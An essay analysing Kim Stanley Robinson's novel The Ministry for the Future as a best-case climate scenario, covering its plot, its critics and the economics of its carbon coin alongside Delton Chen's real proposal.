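# The Ministry for the Future as a best-case climate scenario, and the criticism that it assumes things go right

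## The novel and what "best case" means

*The Ministry for the Future* is a novel by the American science-fiction writer Kim Stanley Robinson, published by Orbit Books in October 2020. It covers about three decades, starting in 2025. A heat wave kills 20 million people in India, and over the following years governments, central banks, protesters and saboteurs between them reduce the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The title is the nickname of a small international body in Zurich whose job is to speak for future generations. Robinson has called the story a best-case scenario, while the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called it "ludicrously unrealistic". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, since the best possible outcome may also be very unlikely. How much they conflict depends largely on what Robinson meant by "best case".

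Robinson was 68 when the book came out and had been writing about the climate for more than twenty years. His reputation rested on the Mars trilogy of the 1990s, about settlers who make Mars habitable. Locus' *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2020), a profile and interview in a science-fiction trade magazine, also lists a trilogy about climate change and ecological disaster, and *New York 2140*, set in a city partly flooded by the sea. He had kept the subject at some distance in those books. In *Interview with Kim Stanley Robinson about his book*, he told Harpignies (2021) in January 2021 that he wanted to face it directly this time.

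### The story and its form

In the novel, the Ministry is created under a real treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which countries set their own emission pledges and review them every five years. Article 16 lets them set up subsidiary bodies, as Climate Matters' *Where Realism Tips Into Optimism* points out. In the novel, they create the Ministry after the first worldwide review of emissions, in 2023, goes badly. The countries that have joined the UN climate convention meet every year at a conference known as a COP, and Salon Futura's *The Ministry for the Future* places the founding at one in Bogotá, shortly before the heat wave.

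That heat wave is so deadly because of its wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity and shows how far sweating can cool the body. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, people without air conditioning die, Robinson said in Nautilus' *Kim Stanley Robinson Holds Out Hope*. In a December 2020 review of the novel for The New York Review of Books, the environmental writer Bill McKibben gives the conditions in the opening chapter as nearly 108°F (42°C) at 60 percent humidity, which works out to almost exactly that level.

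Frank May, a young American aid worker, barely survives and is left with lasting trauma and the conviction that nobody in power is doing enough. Mary Murphy, a former foreign minister of Ireland, runs the Ministry, which has no power to compel anyone. India's government, afraid of a second such event, sends aircraft to spread sunlight-reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere, while a secret network, the Children of Kali, begins to sabotage and kill to stop emissions. Frank takes Mary prisoner in her home and demands that she admit the Ministry's efforts fall short. Through years of strikes, economic depression and further disasters, she presses the heads of the main central banks until they agree to pay in a new currency for carbon kept out of the air. By the 2050s the carbon dioxide level is falling by about five parts per million a year.

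Mary and Frank's story is only about as long as a novella. The rest of the book's 106 mostly short chapters include riddles, meeting notes, essays, a radio host's quarrels with a rude guest, and a monologue by a photon. Unnamed people from all over the world narrate many of them. In The Nation's *Kim Stanley Robinson Bears Witness to Our Climate Futures*, Robinson says that his editor, Tim Holman, suggested a docudrama, and that he had trouble with the idea until he saw that the eyewitness account is a distinct genre. He read about a dozen collections of such accounts, including ones from Germany in the spring of 1945, Napoleon's Waterloo campaign, and France in May 1968. The witnesses in such accounts usually speak years afterwards, summarising the event and saying what they think it meant.

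Having people look back on the 2030s from a distance is an efficient way to tell a story about thirty years of change on every continent. It also tilts the book towards a good ending before any argument has begun, because there must be a later world for those people to live in.

Some admirers found the result hard going; one, writing in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2021), called it "the least novel-like of his novels". The patchwork also makes the book harder to use as a guide, because a planner would want to know what happened during a five-year jump between chapters, even if other readers enjoy the jump. Robinson told Harpignies that when he reread the book after publication, he noticed that the decades "don't follow logically one to the next". He thought he had done this partly on purpose, since real history is chaotic too.

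### A best case he could still believe in

Robinson was using the phrase "best-case" within months of publication. In December 2020 he told Locus that the carbon coin, the novel's new currency, was an important element of "any story describing a best-case outcome". In the interview with Harpignies, from 15 January 2021, he said more directly, "I wanted to portray a best-case scenario". But readers also had to be able to believe in the story, starting from the world as it was, so he thought of the book as "a utopia that you could still believe in". He said that meeting both demands was almost a double bind.

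A best-case scenario, in this sense, is an account of the most favourable course of events that its author thinks could still happen. By 2020 Robinson no longer believed in a gentle path, so he put the catastrophe and the killings into the book. He told Harpignies that he would rather have seen non-violent resistance and new laws, but he expected disasters, and then violent reactions to them, and regarded their place in the story as "a kind of realism". The novel can still be a best case despite the 20 million deaths in its first chapter, because Robinson thought that the best case now started from somewhere near that point.

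A forecast, by contrast, is a judgment about what will probably happen. Robinson is skeptical of forecasts. "Nobody makes a successful prediction of the future," he said in a 2022 New York Times profile, which also ran in The Irish Times as *A utopian future for the planet*, though he allowed that someone might do so by accident. He also would not call himself an optimist about the changes he described, and he told The Nation that he rejected both optimism and pessimism.

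A best case can be believable at every step and still be improbable as a whole. If a path needs ten independent things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole path has a chance of about 11 percent. To refute a best case, a critic therefore has to show that some step could not happen or that a better course was possible, not just that the whole path is improbable.

The novel is not a plan either, in the sense of steps that its author recommends and that somebody in particular could carry out. Robinson told Harpignies he hoped the book would serve as an "idea machine". He warned that some of its supposed solutions might be very bad and provoke a backlash, but said others might deserve money as soon as possible. O'Keefe (2020), who interviewed him for the socialist magazine Jacobin and admired the book, granted that it might not work as a political blueprint. Five years after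 publication, Robinson was calling it a "cognitive map" for the climate crisis. According to *Author Kim Stanley Robinson on climate fiction navigating the climate crisis* (Butler, 2025), he would change little in it except the word "blockchain", by which he had meant only digital money.

### Utopian or realist

The first reviewers disagreed about whether to call the book utopian, though they described much the same story. Canavan (2020), in *Of Course They Would*, called Robinson "our culture's last great utopian" and the novel probably the grimmest he had written. J.R. Burgmann, in Australian Book Review, saw traces of realism and disaster fiction in it but judged it "ultimately a utopian novel". McKibben, in The New York Review of Books, rejected the word. He wrote that Robinson's scheme "is not utopian, it's anti-dystopian, realist to its core", because money, nation-states and central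 banks all survive in it, and change comes through riots, occupations and protest and finally through legislation. *Capitalist realism is dead. Long live utopian realism!* (Monticelli and Frantzen, 2024) describes the book's approach as "utopian realism" because Robinson shows the world both as it is and as it could be.

Much of this disagreement is over the word "utopia." McKibben is right that the book does not contain one if the word means a finished good society, but the others are right if utopian fiction includes stories of a society that is improving. McKibben's term "realist" refers more to the institutions and methods in the story than to the likelihood of its outcome. He thought the outcome might be possible, but part of him feared that Robinson had underestimated the staying power of the status quo.

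Robinson responded by lowering the standard. He told Harpignies that his definition of utopia had changed and that avoiding a mass extinction would now count as a utopian success for the century. "As a utopia, it's a very low bar," he said in the profile that The Irish Times reprinted. But in the novel, people also return half the globe to the wild, billionaires end up with tens of millions, and the people of Hong Kong hold off Beijing and help to change the character of its government. A critic can grant that humanity may avoid a mass extinction and still doubt these other outcomes.

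The novel's dedication to Fredric Jameson is a clue to Robinson's aim. Jameson, a Marxist literary critic who supervised Robinson's doctorate for a time, is usually credited with the remark that people can picture the world ending more easily than they can picture capitalism ending. Robinson told O'Keefe that he would reverse that line. He thinks inventing a better system is not so hard, because you just make up some rules, but it is hard to imagine how anyone gets there from here.

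Writers of utopias have mostly skipped the transition from the existing world to the better one. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), the inhabitants turn their peninsula into an island by digging a trench across it, and critics use "Great Trench" for the break in space or time that separates nearly every later utopia from the known world. The hero of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) sleeps for more than a century and wakes in a reformed America in the year 2000. Robinson wanted to write about the kind of transition that Bellamy's hero slept through. He pictured stages leading from present-day capitalism back to the public spending of the Keynesian era, then to social democracy, democratic socialism, and finally a system that has no name yet. He preferred stages to a sudden revolution because he did not think a society could jump to an entirely different system without mass disruption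 and perhaps failure.

This choice of subject also exposes the book to criticism. Robinson has to make readers believe in what bankers, voters and the governments of India and China do during the transition, while an author who starts after it has to defend only the society that results.

### Early praise and the Crooked Timber seminar

Barack Obama put the novel on his list of favourite books of the year, which appears in Locus' *Barack Obama’s Favorite Books Of 2020* (2020). The journalist Ezra Klein, introducing a podcast interview with Robinson in Vox's *The most important book I've read this year* (2020), named it as the one book of 2020 he would have policymakers and the public read.

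A seminar published in May 2021 by Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics and writers, is more useful for judging the book. Its editor, Farrell (2021), wrote in *The Ministry of the Future* that the seminar was meant less to celebrate the novel further than to help it have an effect in the world, which meant arguing with it. Nine people contributed, including the economists Suresh Naidu and John Quiggin, the political scientist Jessica Green, and Oliver Morton of The Economist, who wrote about solar geoengineering. Robinson answered each of them. He admitted some mistakes, including a passage that wrongly has the Paris Agreement forbid geoengineering. He also agreed with Todd Tucker, of the Roosevelt Institute, that one writes such a story by starting with the outcome and working backward through what it would take, a method planners call backcasting.

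Fukuyama found the novel's course of events far too optimistic, but the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a contributor to the seminar, asked whether it was good enough. In the novel, India remakes its politics and farming after the heat wave, largely from below, while the rich world's central banks create a new financial instrument after a flood destroys Los Angeles. Táíwò asked whether the instrument was really the best the North could do. Robinson replied that he had meant to describe a process led by India that included both responses, and that both had to work.

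Táíwò and Fukuyama disagree with Robinson, from opposite sides, about the limits of what is possible. Settling this requires comparing each step of the story with the economics of the carbon coin, the conduct of real governments and companies, and what has happened to the climate and climate politics since 2020. A separate question is whether a story in which things go right helps people who must plan for a catastrophe. Even a sound best case might mislead readers about the odds, or it might show them steps they would not otherwise have considered. Evidence on this has to come from readers and from the officials and experts who have taken up the book.

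## How the world cuts its emissions in the novel

In Robinson's novel, emissions fall over about thirty years through the actions of voters, pilots, bankers, strikers and assassins, who follow no single plan and often don't know what the others are doing. These actions are spread across the book's 106 chapters, but most have a definite place in a chain of events that runs from the Indian heat wave to a UN climate conference in the 2050s.

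Chapter 8, included in Robinson's *Excerpt from: The Ministry for the Future* (2020), sets out the scale of the problem. Humans burn about 40 gigatons of fossil carbon a year and can burn about 500 more before warming passes 2°C, which gives them twelve or thirteen years at that rate. Companies and states have already located at least 3,000 gigatons, of which private companies own about a quarter and states own the rest. Regulating or frightening oil companies therefore cannot be enough, and some governments that depend on oil income must also stop selling it. Robinson describes the roughly five hundred people who run the nineteen largest producers as patriotic, well-educated parents who want to sell just a little more, rather than as villains.

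### India acts alone

The heat wave strikes in 2025, soon after the Ministry opens. Indians vote out the BJP, the ruling Hindu nationalist party, and a coalition takes over. In chapter 31 the coalition nationalises the energy companies, shuts coal-fired power stations and builds solar plants. Chapter 52 describes Indian farming shifting towards the organic, labour-intensive methods of the small state of Sikkim, with strong local government modelled on that of Kerala, which has a long history of Communist rule.

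India's quickest response is solar geoengineering. The Indian pilot who narrates chapter 10 describes 200 old aircraft, mostly Soviet-built Ilyushins, flying several thousand missions over seven months. They climb to 60,000 feet (about 18,000 metres) and release a mixture, mostly sulphur dioxide, that reflects about 0.2% of incoming sunlight. People compare the effect to that of one or two eruptions like Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. Badim Bahadur, Mary's chief of staff, expects it to last three or four years at most. The flights give India time but remove no carbon from the air.

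The flights also carry serious risks. Mary warns Badim that if the particles stop the monsoon, India will have doubled its own misery. Pakistan and China object, and somebody fires a missile that narrowly misses one of the planes. But the flights continue, the monsoon does not fail, and the pilot reports years later that India has had no comparable heat wave since. The pilot remains furious at foreign critics who had not lost anyone.

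India can do all this without anyone's consent because it has the aircraft, the factories that make the particles, and authority over its own power stations and land. But acting alone limits what it can achieve, since closing every coal plant in India would not cut other countries' emissions.

### A ministry that can only ask

The Ministry for the Future, which is supposed to deal with the rest of the world, has a remit covering everyone alive and everyone to come, but it has no territory and no police. Chapter 3, in Robinson's *Read a sample from THE MINISTRY FOR THE FUTURE*, explains how it came about. Before the first global review, 108 countries had promised to strengthen their pledges, but together they produced only about 15 percent of emissions. At COP29, in 2024, delegates made the new body permanent, unlike earlier ones, which had met only during the yearly conference. They charged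 it with speaking for future citizens, whose rights "are as valid as our own", and with defending living creatures that cannot speak for themselves by promoting their "legal standing and physical protection".

Legal standing is the right to bring a case before a court. Tatiana Voznesenskaya, a former Russian official who heads the Ministry's legal division, wants courts to grant it to people who do not exist yet, so that living lawyers can sue on their behalf. Her argument is respectable, since courts and constitutions have extended legal recognition to more groups over the centuries, and Ecuador has given standing to ecosystems. But she tells Mary in chapter 9 that even if they won this point, they would face a bigger problem, the weakness of international courts. Nations accept rulings when they like them, and "there is no sheriff for the world". By chapter 56 the legal route still looks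 nearly hopeless.

The Ministry's economist, Dick Bosworth, works on a less obvious form of the same injustice, which is how economists discount the future. They usually count a benefit for less the later it arrives, so at a high discount rate the welfare of people a century from now counts for almost nothing. In chapter 32 he compares this to a rugby match between the All Blacks, New Zealand's national team, and a team of three-year-olds, and says the Ministry's job is to play for the three-year-olds. India has adopted a rate that takes account of seven generations, which makes expensive climate policies look worthwhile.

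In the online book club behind Alexander's *Our Ministry for the Future reading*, Kevin Werbach noticed that the Ministry's $60 billion budget was about twenty times that of the entire United Nations. Real governments would have to be unusually generous to grant this, and the Ministry would still be unable to order anyone to do anything. Robinson found the same weakness in real institutions when he visited the World Trade Organization and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, after the book came out. In the interview *Unlocking institutional imagination* (Robinson and Murphy, 2024), he recalled that staff there wanted rapid change but member states held them back.

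### Sabotage, killings and the bankers' first answer

When Frank takes Mary prisoner in chapter 25, he argues that about a hundred people are, from the standpoint of the future, mass murderers, and that the Ministry should be killing some of them. Shaken, she raises the idea of a secret "black wing" with Badim and learns that he already has one. Carson (2026) quotes their conversation in *Kim Stanley Robinson, Ministry For the Future (2020)*. Badim admits that some coal plants may have "experienced problems" and says that construction of new ones has fallen by 80 percent worldwide. Asked whether anyone has been hurt or killed, he answers, "Not on purpose."

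Others kill on purpose, and in chapter 33 an assassin from the Children of Kali describes murdering an arms manufacturer who was asleep in a fortified house. In chapter 39 a group holds the business leaders at the Davos meeting hostage and makes them watch films about the climate crisis. Then, on Crash Day, swarms of small drones foul the engines of sixty passenger jets within a few hours, killing about 7,000 people. Twenty more planes crash a month later, drones begin to sink container ships, and the Children of Kali issue a manifesto demanding an end to all transport that burns fossil fuel. They also announce that they have infected cattle with mad cow disease to stop people eating beef.

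In the novel, the attacks are frighteningly effective at cutting emissions. Commercial flights run empty and then stop, and a character estimates that this cuts the world's carbon burn by a tenth "in a single day". The attacks also help cause a worldwide recession, and a full depression follows a few years later. Yet the public never rallies behind the airlines or demands a crackdown large enough to end the campaign. Robinson writes that people shrug when they hear of later attacks on yachts and private jets.

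The novel doesn't make clear how much of this the Ministry directs. The Institute for Anarchist Studies' *Salvaging the Future* treats Badim's organisation and the Children of Kali as possibly the same group. Robinson intended the uncertainty, and in the seminar that Farrell edited he compared Badim's story to a detective novel with too few clues, in which readers must decide what Badim did or authorised, and so what they would approve. This makes for a good moral exercise, but it also means that readers can't tell from the book how much of the fall in emissions depends on murder.

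Meanwhile Mary tries a lawful approach. In chapter 42 her staff propose the carbon coin, which central banks would issue as payment for keeping carbon out of the air or removing it. Unlike the Ministry, central banks can create money, and they don't need a parliament to vote a budget first. But nobody can force them to use that power this way. Nick Robins, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, describes Mary's visits to the central banks in his review. Jane Yablonski, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, says that saving the world is "not our purview". The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and Germany's Bundesbank are no more receptive. China's central bank looks the most promising, but it does nothing either. By chapter 50, near the middle of the book, the main plan has failed.

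### Los Angeles and the bankers' second answer

In chapter 59, an atmospheric river, a long stream of moist air from the Pacific, floods the whole Los Angeles basin. A young woman who hates the city helps stranded people to safety in her kayak, and is excited that someone will now have to rebuild the place.

Public support for the Ministry grows after the flood, and protests and strikes spread. Mary suspects Badim of being involved in them. When she meets the central bankers again in chapter 60, Madame Chan, the Chinese representative, tells her that China already agrees. The others come to agree too, and together they form the Climate Coalition of Central Banks to manage the coin. That night attackers destroy the Ministry's offices in Zurich. Mary's Swiss guards take her over a glacier to hide her, and hackers temporarily shut down Swiss bank accounts.

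Reviewers order these events differently. In Robins's account, the coalition forms after further ecological disasters and the worst financial crisis for a century. In Informed Comment's, a deadly American heat wave, debt strikes by students and poor countries, and marches by millions also put pressure on the bankers. But Reboil, a wiki written by a reader, lists the heat wave in chapter 69 and the student strike that topples the banks in chapter 75, both well after the agreement. Robinson jumps about in time, so the chapters may not follow the order of events. If they do, the bankers give in after one flood, a depression and a wave of protest, before their own industry collapses, which is a more generous assumption about them than the reviewers' versions suggest.

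Robinson resists the idea that bankers are the heroes. When asked in the seminar whether they could save the climate, he said no and listed thirteen chapters that contain mass action, including worker strikes around the world and a month-long takeover of Paris. In his account, the central banks act "under pressure from people and events". Suresh Naidu, the Columbia economist, saw less popular control in the story. He asked why governments in crisis would give central banks so much freedom, and what would stop the banks from going back on the coin later. He wrote that the officials who save the day answer mainly to their own consciences, with some prodding from terrorist attacks and Frank's midnight visit. Each is right about part of the book, because crowds help push the central bankers to act, but voters have no way to hold them to the policy.

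### From the coin to falling carbon dioxide

The carbon coin has to reach the people who own the carbon, most importantly in Saudi Arabia. A military coup there removes the royal family in chapter 69, and the new rulers claim coins for the oil they leave in the ground. Alexander, in *Our Ministry for the Future reading part 4*, also notes a green, left-wing government in Brazil that protects the rainforest, and an attack that knocks out Russian oil production in midwinter. The African Union sends drones to disarm the guards at a foreign-owned mine in Namibia and gives the mine to its workers. On a much smaller scale, a farmer's wife in chapter 80 learns that the carbon stored in the family's land is worth a large sum.

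American students then refuse to repay their loans, and the strike brings down the banking system. Governments rescue the banks only in return for control over them. By then the Ministry has launched YourLock, a user-owned social media platform that offers small-scale banking, so people have somewhere else to put their money. One member of Alexander's club doubted the figures. In the novel, student payments bring the banks a trillion dollars a year, but in 2018 banks held only about $0.6 trillion of student debt in total, and the federal government held about $1 trillion. A strike over mortgages or consumer loans would fit the plot better, though it would be harder to organise.

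The killing winds down at about the same time. In chapter 78, a visitor who may be Badim tells the leaders of the Children of Kali to stop, arguing that lawful politics can now do the rest. A reviewer on the blog Asking the Wrong Questions wondered in 2021 whether anyone could stop such violence once it had started, a question Robinson barely pursues.

Carbon dioxide peaks at 470 parts per million and first falls in chapter 89. The last part of Alexander's *Our Ministry for the Future reading* traces the fall to kelp growing in shallow seas and, above all, to projects that the coin pays for. Crews in Antarctica have pumped water from beneath the glaciers to slow the ice's slide into the sea, and others have dyed the Arctic Ocean yellow so that it reflects more sunlight. At the COP in chapter 94, delegates gather in front of a poster of the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the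 air, which now bends downward. Mary retires soon afterwards, and Badim, the founder of the black wing, takes over the Ministry.

The world succeeds, but with heavy losses. After the 20 million deaths in India, another heat wave kills hundreds of thousands of people in the United States, and Americans elsewhere mostly ignore it. The Arctic Ocean loses all its summer ice in the 2030s. Some 140 million people become climate refugees, and one of them, in chapter 48, is on day 1,859 in a camp, after more than five years there. The Paris uprising fails. Species continue to die out even as the coin takes hold. Tatiana, the lawyer who had told Mary that the rule of law was all they had, is assassinated in the same chapter that reports the first fall in carbon dioxide. At the triumphant COP, delegates still list failed states, nuclear materials and the position of women as unsolved problems.

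### Who can make anyone do anything

The novel's actors fall into five groups, and each lacks a power that one of the others has.

| Actors | What they can enforce | What they cannot do | Whom they work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty bodies: the COP and the Ministry | Almost nothing against an unwilling state | Tax, police or create money | Member states, courts and, through Mary, the central banks |
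| Central banks | The terms on which they issue carbon coins | Close a mine or pass a law | One another, with China in favour first |
| National governments acting alone | Law, ownership and military orders at home | Cut other countries' emissions | Few others at first; China later copies India's farm reforms |
| Citizens' movements | Strikes, refusal to pay debts, local projects | Guarantee what those in power do next | Loose allies abroad and users of YourLock |
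| Secret groups | Fear, and higher costs for anyone burning carbon | Build or pay for a replacement | One another and perhaps Badim |

The Ministry's staff connect most of these groups. Mary offers the bankers a way to pay for cutting carbon, while Badim is in touch with saboteurs who make burning it dangerous. Mary commands neither group, and Badim keeps the details from her so that she can deny knowing them. The combination works in the novel partly because the public never gets to vote on it.

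### Táíwò's objection

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, writing for the Crooked Timber seminar, noticed that these powers also divide along the line between rich and poor countries. He began with two real storms. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, federal relief and insurance money softened the damage. After Cyclone Idai hit Mozambique, Malawi and Zimbabwe in 2019, nearly 100,000 Mozambicans were still in makeshift shelters a year later. The novel draws a different contrast between North and South, in which the heat wave transforms India but the North's political systems change little after Los Angeles drowns.

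Táíwò could see a reason for this. A rich state can use its resources to house people after a flood, but it can also use them to fund programmes such as COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against American political groups. Radical change may therefore have less room in the North. But he worried that this explanation lets Northerners off too easily. People in the South would take their share of the risk on their own land and in their own homes, while Mary's colleagues took theirs in meetings. He therefore doubted that a new financial instrument was the best the North could do, and asked what stops everyone else from learning from Kerala and Sikkim if India can.

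Robinson accepted much of the history behind the objection. He replied that capital is mostly in rich countries, that its owners rarely give it away, and that the Paris Agreement could fail as the League of Nations did. But he rejected what he called a "lose-lose situation", in which writing about central banks makes elites the saviours and writing about India leaves the work to "far-away people of color". He said his story needed both. He also pointed to the treaty's promise that developed nations will pay more, and to one calculation of fair shares under which the United States would owe an enormous sum.

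This is a better answer to the charge that the book leaves the hard work to the South than to Táíwò's question about the North. Robinson could also have pointed to the American student strike, which changes who controls the banks and goes well beyond a new financial instrument. But he did not explain why the flooding of a city in California doesn't change American politics the way the heat wave changes India's. The difference matters for judging the scenario because voters chose the coalition behind India's reforms, while the North's main contribution depends on a few officials continuing to support it.

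### Where the story needs things to go right

Some of the events below would be harder to bring about than others, and several depend on earlier ones. For instance, the new Saudi rulers would have no coins to claim if the bankers had not agreed to issue them.

1. After failing to meet their pledges, the world's governments create a permanent body for future generations and fund it lavishly (chapter 3).
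2. Indian voters answer the heat wave by electing a coalition that closes coal plants and reforms farming, and it keeps its promises (chapters 31 and 52).
3. India's geoengineering cools the country without stopping the monsoon or starting a war (chapters 9 and 10).
4. Sabotage and murder scare people away from burning carbon, and neither the public nor the security services turn on the climate cause (chapters 33 and 51).
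5. The flooding of Los Angeles leads people to support the Ministry instead of looking for someone else to blame (chapters 59 and 60).
6. The major central banks, including those of rivals such as China and the United States, agree on the carbon coin and stand by it (chapter 60).
7. New rulers in Saudi Arabia accept payment for leaving their oil in the ground (chapter 69).
8. A debt strike breaks the private banks, and governments take control of them instead of rescuing them on the old terms (chapter 75).
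9. The Children of Kali stop killing when someone asks them to (chapter 78).
10. Carbon removal works on a large enough scale to lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air (chapter 89).
11. Pumping water from beneath the Antarctic glaciers slows them before the seas rise much further (chapter 93).

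## The carbon coin and the central banks

Much of the plot in the second half of Robinson's novel depends on the carbon coin. He took it from a real proposal, so economists can examine it as a policy.

### How the coin works

Mary first hears the plan for a carbon coin in chapter 42, which Robinson wrote as the clipped notes of Janus Athena, the Ministry's expert on artificial intelligence. Anyone who leaves a ton of carbon unburned, or captures and stores a ton, earns one coin, and smaller amounts earn a fraction of a coin. Inspectors must certify that the carbon will stay out of the air for an agreed period, typically a century. The owner can then immediately exchange the coin for any other currency.

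Robinson is inconsistent about how much carbon a coin represents. Janus Athena speaks of a ton of carbon, but the bankers' final agreement, as extracted in Blue Mass Group's *from Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2021), pays for a ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Burning a ton of carbon produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so the two versions differ nearly fourfold. Robinson gave a third figure, one coin for every hundred tons, in Resources' podcast interview *Facing Fears and Imagining Innovation for Climate Change with Kim Stanley Robinson*, after the 2021 UN conference in Glasgow. The inconsistency hardly matters in a novel, but anyone issuing a real coin would have to settle the unit before setting a price.

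The coin has value because central banks promise to buy it back at a minimum price. Traders may push the price higher, but it can't fall below the floor as long as people believe the promise. The Ministry could not issue coins itself, since it lacks the reserves to buy them all back. The banks also announce in advance how fast the coin will gain value, and they back it with hundred-year bonds that pay a guaranteed return. At a hypothetical 2 percent a year, a coin worth $100 would be worth about $724 after a century. Mary asks why anyone would care about a payoff so far away, and Janus Athena points out that investors can sell the bonds long before then. Dick, the economist, worries instead that people will find the coin so safe that they hoard it and stop investing in anything else. Janus Athena suggests keeping the return low to prevent this.

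Mary recognises the scheme as a form of quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money and uses it to buy bonds, to lower interest rates and encourage lending. Ordinarily the new money goes first to whoever sold the bonds. Under carbon quantitative easing, it goes first to people who have cut or removed carbon, then circulates like any other money. Janus Athena also wants a rising carbon tax, and reports that the tax and the coin together work ten times as well as either alone, but admits to not knowing why.

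Someone has to check all these claims. In the final agreement, the central banks lend ordinary money to a fund at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks. The fund pays for a verification service so large that it is "almost a full employment plan all by itself". Janus Athena expects some cheating and leaves it to ordinary policing.

Each carbon coin is digital and carries an identity that shows where it is. In the seminar that Farrell edited, Jessica Green quotes a later passage in which the Ministry's legal expert describes the effect on tax havens once ordinary money works the same way: "If you do manage to hide it, it isn't really money anymore." A rich person can hide wealth today because banks in some countries don't tell tax authorities who owns an account. If every unit of money has a recorded holder, and nobody accepts unrecorded money, the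 owner must either declare the fortune or lose the use of it. The carbon coin could not do this alone, because dollars already in a tax haven would stay there. Governments would have to put their own currencies on a similar register and stop honouring the old kind, which is a far bigger reform than paying people for carbon.

### Delton Chen's proposal

The "Chen paper" that Janus Athena mentions is real. Delton Chen, an Australian civil engineer, published it with two co-authors in 2018. Robinson came across it by chance and, according to Trellis' *Can a 'carbon coin' save the world?*, contacted Chen, who reviewed the novel with him before publication.

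Chen now calls the policy the Global Carbon Reward. Applicants would receive a conditional grant. According to Planet Forward's *Can a new currency guide global decarbonization?*, the grant gains monetary value only after someone has measured, reported and verified the cut in emissions. A new Carbon Exchange Authority would manage the scheme. According to the encyclopedia article *Carbon quantitative easing*, the authority would also design the price floor, while a separate board representing the central banks would approve the creation of money. The central banks would promise to buy the reward at the floor price, without having to assess projects such as wind farms or peat bogs themselves. South China Morning Post's *Climate change* likens this promise to the way Hong Kong links its dollar to another currency.

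The novel is bolder than Chen's current design in several ways. Janus Athena expects the coin to eventually replace the US dollar as the world's benchmark currency. Chen told Kanebridge News' *Could a ‘Carbon Coin’ Save the Planet?* that nobody could use his version to buy things, so the dollar would be safe. His central banks guarantee the price for only about a decade ahead and offer "guidance" for the rest of the century, which is a much easier promise to keep than a hundred-year bond. But Chen asks more of fossil fuel owners. *Carbon Reward Policy* (Chen, 2025) would pay for retiring fossil energy assets early and replacing them with clean energy, whereas Robinson's Saudis earn coins just for leaving their oil in the ground. Chen has kept revising the proposal, so some of these differences may be newer than the novel.

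Chen claims in Smart Cities Council's *Key to averting climate tipping points* that the reward would unlock $5 trillion to $10 trillion a year without burdening governments, firms or taxpayers. The money is supposed to come from private investors, who would buy the reward because central banks support its price. Nobody has tried this. In late 2022 Chen's team wanted to raise $6.5 million for a demonstration of about three years, and he told Trellis that it would begin by collecting the views of business decision-makers: "we're not going to build a currency straightaway". In mid-2026, in Smart Cities Council's *The Carbon Reward*, he was still describing a proposal and inviting cities to help prove it.

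### What the coins would cost

Suppose each coin is worth $100 and pays for avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. A firm that closes power plants emitting 5 million tonnes a year would earn $500 million a year for as long as the plants would otherwise have run. Paying for 10 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of global emissions, would cost $1 trillion annually.

Central banks have created larger sums than this. The total assets of the US Federal Reserve grew by about $3 trillion in 2020, mainly because it bought government bonds and mortgage securities during the pandemic. Trellis put worldwide quantitative easing since the start of the pandemic at $11 trillion. Robinson often cites this kind of spending, and it shows that central banks can create a trillion dollars when they think they must.

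But the bonds that central banks bought in 2020 could later be sold or held until the borrowers repaid, which would take the money back out of the economy. A central bank that pays out carbon coins gets a certificate saying that some coal is still underground, and it can't sell that to anyone, so the payment is really a grant. The payments also have to continue for decades. Even at the $1 trillion a year in this example, they would total $30 trillion over thirty years.

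If the carbon coin is a grant, it may not need a new currency. Naidu (2021), in *This Is How It Gets Better*, asked why governments couldn't just pay cash for each ton of carbon that recipients prove to a regulator they have stored. He saw no clear economic or administrative advantage in going through the financial system, but he did see a political one. No world government exists to collect a tax or pay a subsidy, and the big central banks, which already coordinate with one another, are the nearest thing to one.

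Robinson replied that he didn't know whether cash would work as well and would like to hear economists discuss it. He gave a better answer in the Resources interview. At the Glasgow conference he had watched negotiators keep returning to the money that rich countries owe poor ones and don't want to hand over. With the coin, he said, "this wouldn't be someone's money, this would be new money". A finance minister who pays cash has to take it from a budget that voters care about. The coin avoids that, although people would still pay through higher prices if it caused inflation.

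### Who is paid, and for what

Todd Tucker quoted a line from late in the novel, when coal is "just a black rock" that earns money for whoever leaves it alone. He asked who gets the coin, since any number of people can leave the same lump of coal alone, whereas it is clear whom to pay when a company digs up coal and sells it.

Robinson's answer was based on ownership. He had been thinking of easements, in which a landowner accepts a permanent limit on the use of the land, often for payment. A state such as West Virginia might also declare its coal a public good, as he said California had done with water, and its people would then collect the money. He admitted that this "would eventually require lots of money" but thought governments could manage it by spreading the payments over time.

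By the novel's own figures, companies and states would have to leave about 2,500 gigatons of carbon in the ground. Paying $100 a ton for that would cost $250 trillion, which is more than twice the world's annual output, or $2.5 trillion a year if spread over a century. The total would be much smaller if the banks paid only for deposits that would otherwise have been mined. The bankers' agreement does limit payment to carbon that people would have burned "in the ordinary course of things", but someone would have to decide which carbon qualifies.

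Sam Kortum, a Yale economist, explained why it is hard to reward people for cutting emissions in *Could a New Global Currency Help Avoid the Climate Crisis?*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Pricing Nature. A carbon tax charges you for whatever you emit, but a reward depends on what you would have emitted otherwise, which nobody can observe. A traveller could ask for money to fly economy by saying he had planned to fly business class. A company could draw up plans for a filthy factory and then collect coins for building a cleaner one. The podcast's hosts suggested paying only for carbon removed from the air, because inspectors can measure it. That would solve the problem but exclude the oil states, and Robinson thinks they will not stop selling oil unless somebody makes up their lost income.

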